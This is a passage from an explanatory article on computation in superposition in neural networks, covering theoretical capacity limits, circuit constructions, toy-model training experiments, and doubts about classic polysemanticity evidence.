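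*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives an upper limit on how many computations a network's weights can hold. A general-purpose network must be able to store instructions for whichever task it learns. Suppose the task is to output a list of m′ different ANDs in some order. Each of the m′! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. An n × n matrix of 8-bit weights holds 8n² bits, so n must be at least about 1,500.

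In general, if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. Adler and Shavit proved that a similar limit holds even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. They also constructed networks that come close to the limit and make no errors on inputs with at most two active features. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

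The √m result of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this limit, even though m features have about m²/2 pairs, because computing every pair is one fixed task and the weights don't have to record which pairs to compute. The two papers also differ in how many gates fit into many layers, about d¹·⁵ compared with almost d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) associates the larger number with thresholding after each stage, which restores exact zeros and ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks and guarantees also differ.

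### Many small networks in one large one

In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. Suppose there are T small networks, or circuits, each with its own task and d neurons per layer. The large network has D neurons per layer, which is too few to give each circuit its own. The circuits can still share it:

1. Assignment: several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a circuit, and each large neuron serves many circuits.
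2. Addition: each weight in the large network is the sum of what the circuits that use that connection need there.
3. Running: an input activates only a few circuits, and the rest receive zeros.
4. Reading: the average of the large neurons that represent a circuit's neuron gives its value.

The copies in the first step reduce interference between circuits. If five large neurons each hold a copy of the value 1, and another active circuit adds 1 to one of them, their average is 1.2. With only one copy, the result would be 2.

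The researchers calculated that the number of circuits could grow in proportion to the large network's weights, rather than its neurons, but their noise calculation worked only for a single layer. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights are still part of the sums. They pick up a little noise from the active circuits and pass it on to the next layer, where all the other circuits' weights do the same. If nothing stops this, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where Td is the total number of neurons in the circuits and D is the number in the large network. This factor is more than 1 whenever Td is larger than D, which is the only case where the circuits need to share neurons.

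A corrected construction from 2025 uses the flat part of ReLU to stop the noise. It requires circuits that ignore small disturbances while inactive, so a neuron in the large network that serves only inactive circuits stays at exactly zero. Noise can then pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use. Any two circuits share at most one of the large network's neurons that represent a given position. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

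If z circuits are active at once, the number that fit is now at most about

T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the limit still depends on the number of weights. The reason is much the same as in Adler and Shavit's proof. Specifying each circuit takes some minimum number of bits, and the large network has only its weights to hold them.

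For example, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer has room for 100 separate circuits of ten neurons each. If the circuits share neurons, the formula gives the following limits.

| Circuits active at once | Circuits that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 |

With ten circuits active at once, sharing gains nothing.

In practice the gain can be much smaller. In a test of the corrected construction, researchers set the weights by hand to fit 557 circuits of four neurons each into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network could hold only 250 circuits if they shared no neurons, while the formula allows 62,500. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer. With one circuit active at a time, every circuit did better than guessing for the first two rotations, but some failed after that. With three active at once, at least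 one circuit failed on the first rotation.

### What sparse use makes possible

In these constructions, a weight can be a compromise between many circuits. This works because each input uses only a few of them. The number of circuits that fit falls with the square of z, the number active at once. Adler and Shavit's construction is even more sensitive to how many features are active. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, allowing v active features multiplies the network size it needs by about v·2ᵛ, which is 8 for two features and more than 10,000 for ten.

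This frugality applies to the number of circuits, but each circuit can still weigh many cues and occupy many neurons. In the hand-built test, six neurons in the large network represented each circuit neuron, so a circuit with four neurons per layer occupied 24 in each layer of the large network. Each group of six carries the same value, so its neurons are not separate cues.

A network can have few active circuits even when most of its neurons are active. For example, a pair of neurons that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) outputs a constant 1 for any x above 1, although both neurons are active. In that range, the pair blocks small disturbances to x just as a silent neuron does. Frequent neuron activity in a language model is therefore weak evidence against circuits in superposition.

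Interference also complicates the reversal test for compensatory decisions. The small contributions that Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary exploited may have been interference from inactive circuits rather than cues. Reversing enough interference could therefore make a network fail the test even if its output depends on only one cue.

### What small trained networks learn

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best-known test case, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, is a network with 50 neurons trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which are nonzero at once. Without superposition, the best it can do is roughly to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than this, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

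Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The original network had a residual connection that passed the inputs through random, slightly overlapping directions. This was equivalent to changing the target from ReLU(x) to

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the others' outputs. The network's advantage came from fitting this accidental extra term. When the researchers set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that they had first trained with M and then trained further without it. They did not fully work out what the original network does, but the control is convincing evidence that its low loss did not come from superposition.

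A follow-up that shares an author with that paper got superposition from the same task by changing the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. This change in loss can reverse which of two networks scores better. A network with an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the rest has an average squared error of 0.50, which is lower than the 0.56 of a network with an error of 0.75 on every output. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.50 and 0.32, so the second network has the lower loss.

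Trained on squared errors, their network again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. Trained on the fourth power of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the loss from learning only half. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. As in the pentagon, the outputs were too small, at about 0.81 of the right value.

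Training can produce shared computation of the predicted kind, with few neurons per function and many functions per neuron, but in this experiment it did so only when the loss strongly penalised neglecting any function. Neither version of the experiment shows which solution training on a language model's loss would produce.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on Hänni and colleagues' task of computing every pairwise AND, using 100 inputs with three on at a time. The networks learned a dense solution instead of the sparse construction. Each neuron had a nonzero weight on every input, about 0.1 for roughly three quarters of them and about −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four types, depending on their two weights. The table shows each type's activations with a constant of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

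| Inputs that are on | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first 0.1 | Only the second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Every neuron therefore contributes to every output. The networks still had this design even when there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

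This counts against the idea that shared computation must use few neurons per function. But the dense solution also needed sparse inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, training began to favour cruder solutions, such as adding about 0.4 for each member of the pair that was on. These networks also had only one layer of neurons, so they did not have to stop noise from passing between layers. In a preliminary experiment with other one-layer toy models, circuits were spread over many neurons until the researcher added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from an earlier layer. The circuits then connected to only a few neurons.

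### Were the classic examples misread?

Evidence from larger models is less direct. The first evidence was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as expected if a network has more features than neurons. The example that introduced superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says they misread it. They had assumed that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit like it.

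InceptionV1's last layer also seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata attributes these mostly to an architecture that made deep layers hard to train. When he used later improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones.

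Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a network can store features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features even though the features don't overlap. Random starting weights can also leave two features on one neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons active for both senses of a word like "bank" just respond to the word, and it attributes only a small remainder to superposition.

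Herbst and colleagues compared how well a concept can be identified from one neuron and from several. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often worked nearly as well as many, while in dense models one neuron worked much worse than many. They infer that sparse routing reduces superposition, so dense models would have more of it. However, the same gap would appear without superposition if concepts lay along perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

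Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found that the MLP blocks used fewer parts than they had neurons. The result comes from one small model, and the method's penalties favour low counts, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if MLP blocks held many more computations than neurons.

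If Cammarata is right, the mathematics of interference and the limits on what a layer can compute still hold. Some overlap in the residual stream is also unavoidable. The 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear job. If 100,000 neurons wrote unrelated features in random directions at equal strength, the noise would be about √(100,000/4,096), or five times the signal. inneratom-ai's count suggests that large dense models need roughly that many neurons for one token. So either most of these neurons write very weakly, or many of them write related things, as Shone and Dunlap found for neurons involved in recalling a fact.

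The claim that MLP weights are dense because unrelated circuits have to share them is the part of the argument that would fail. Rare use would then have a simpler explanation: when a neuron for steam engines is silent, its output weights have no effect, whether or not they serve any other purpose. Its input weights could be dense because recognising a steam engine takes many cues, and each cue's weight would be a compromise between the different texts in which the cue appears.
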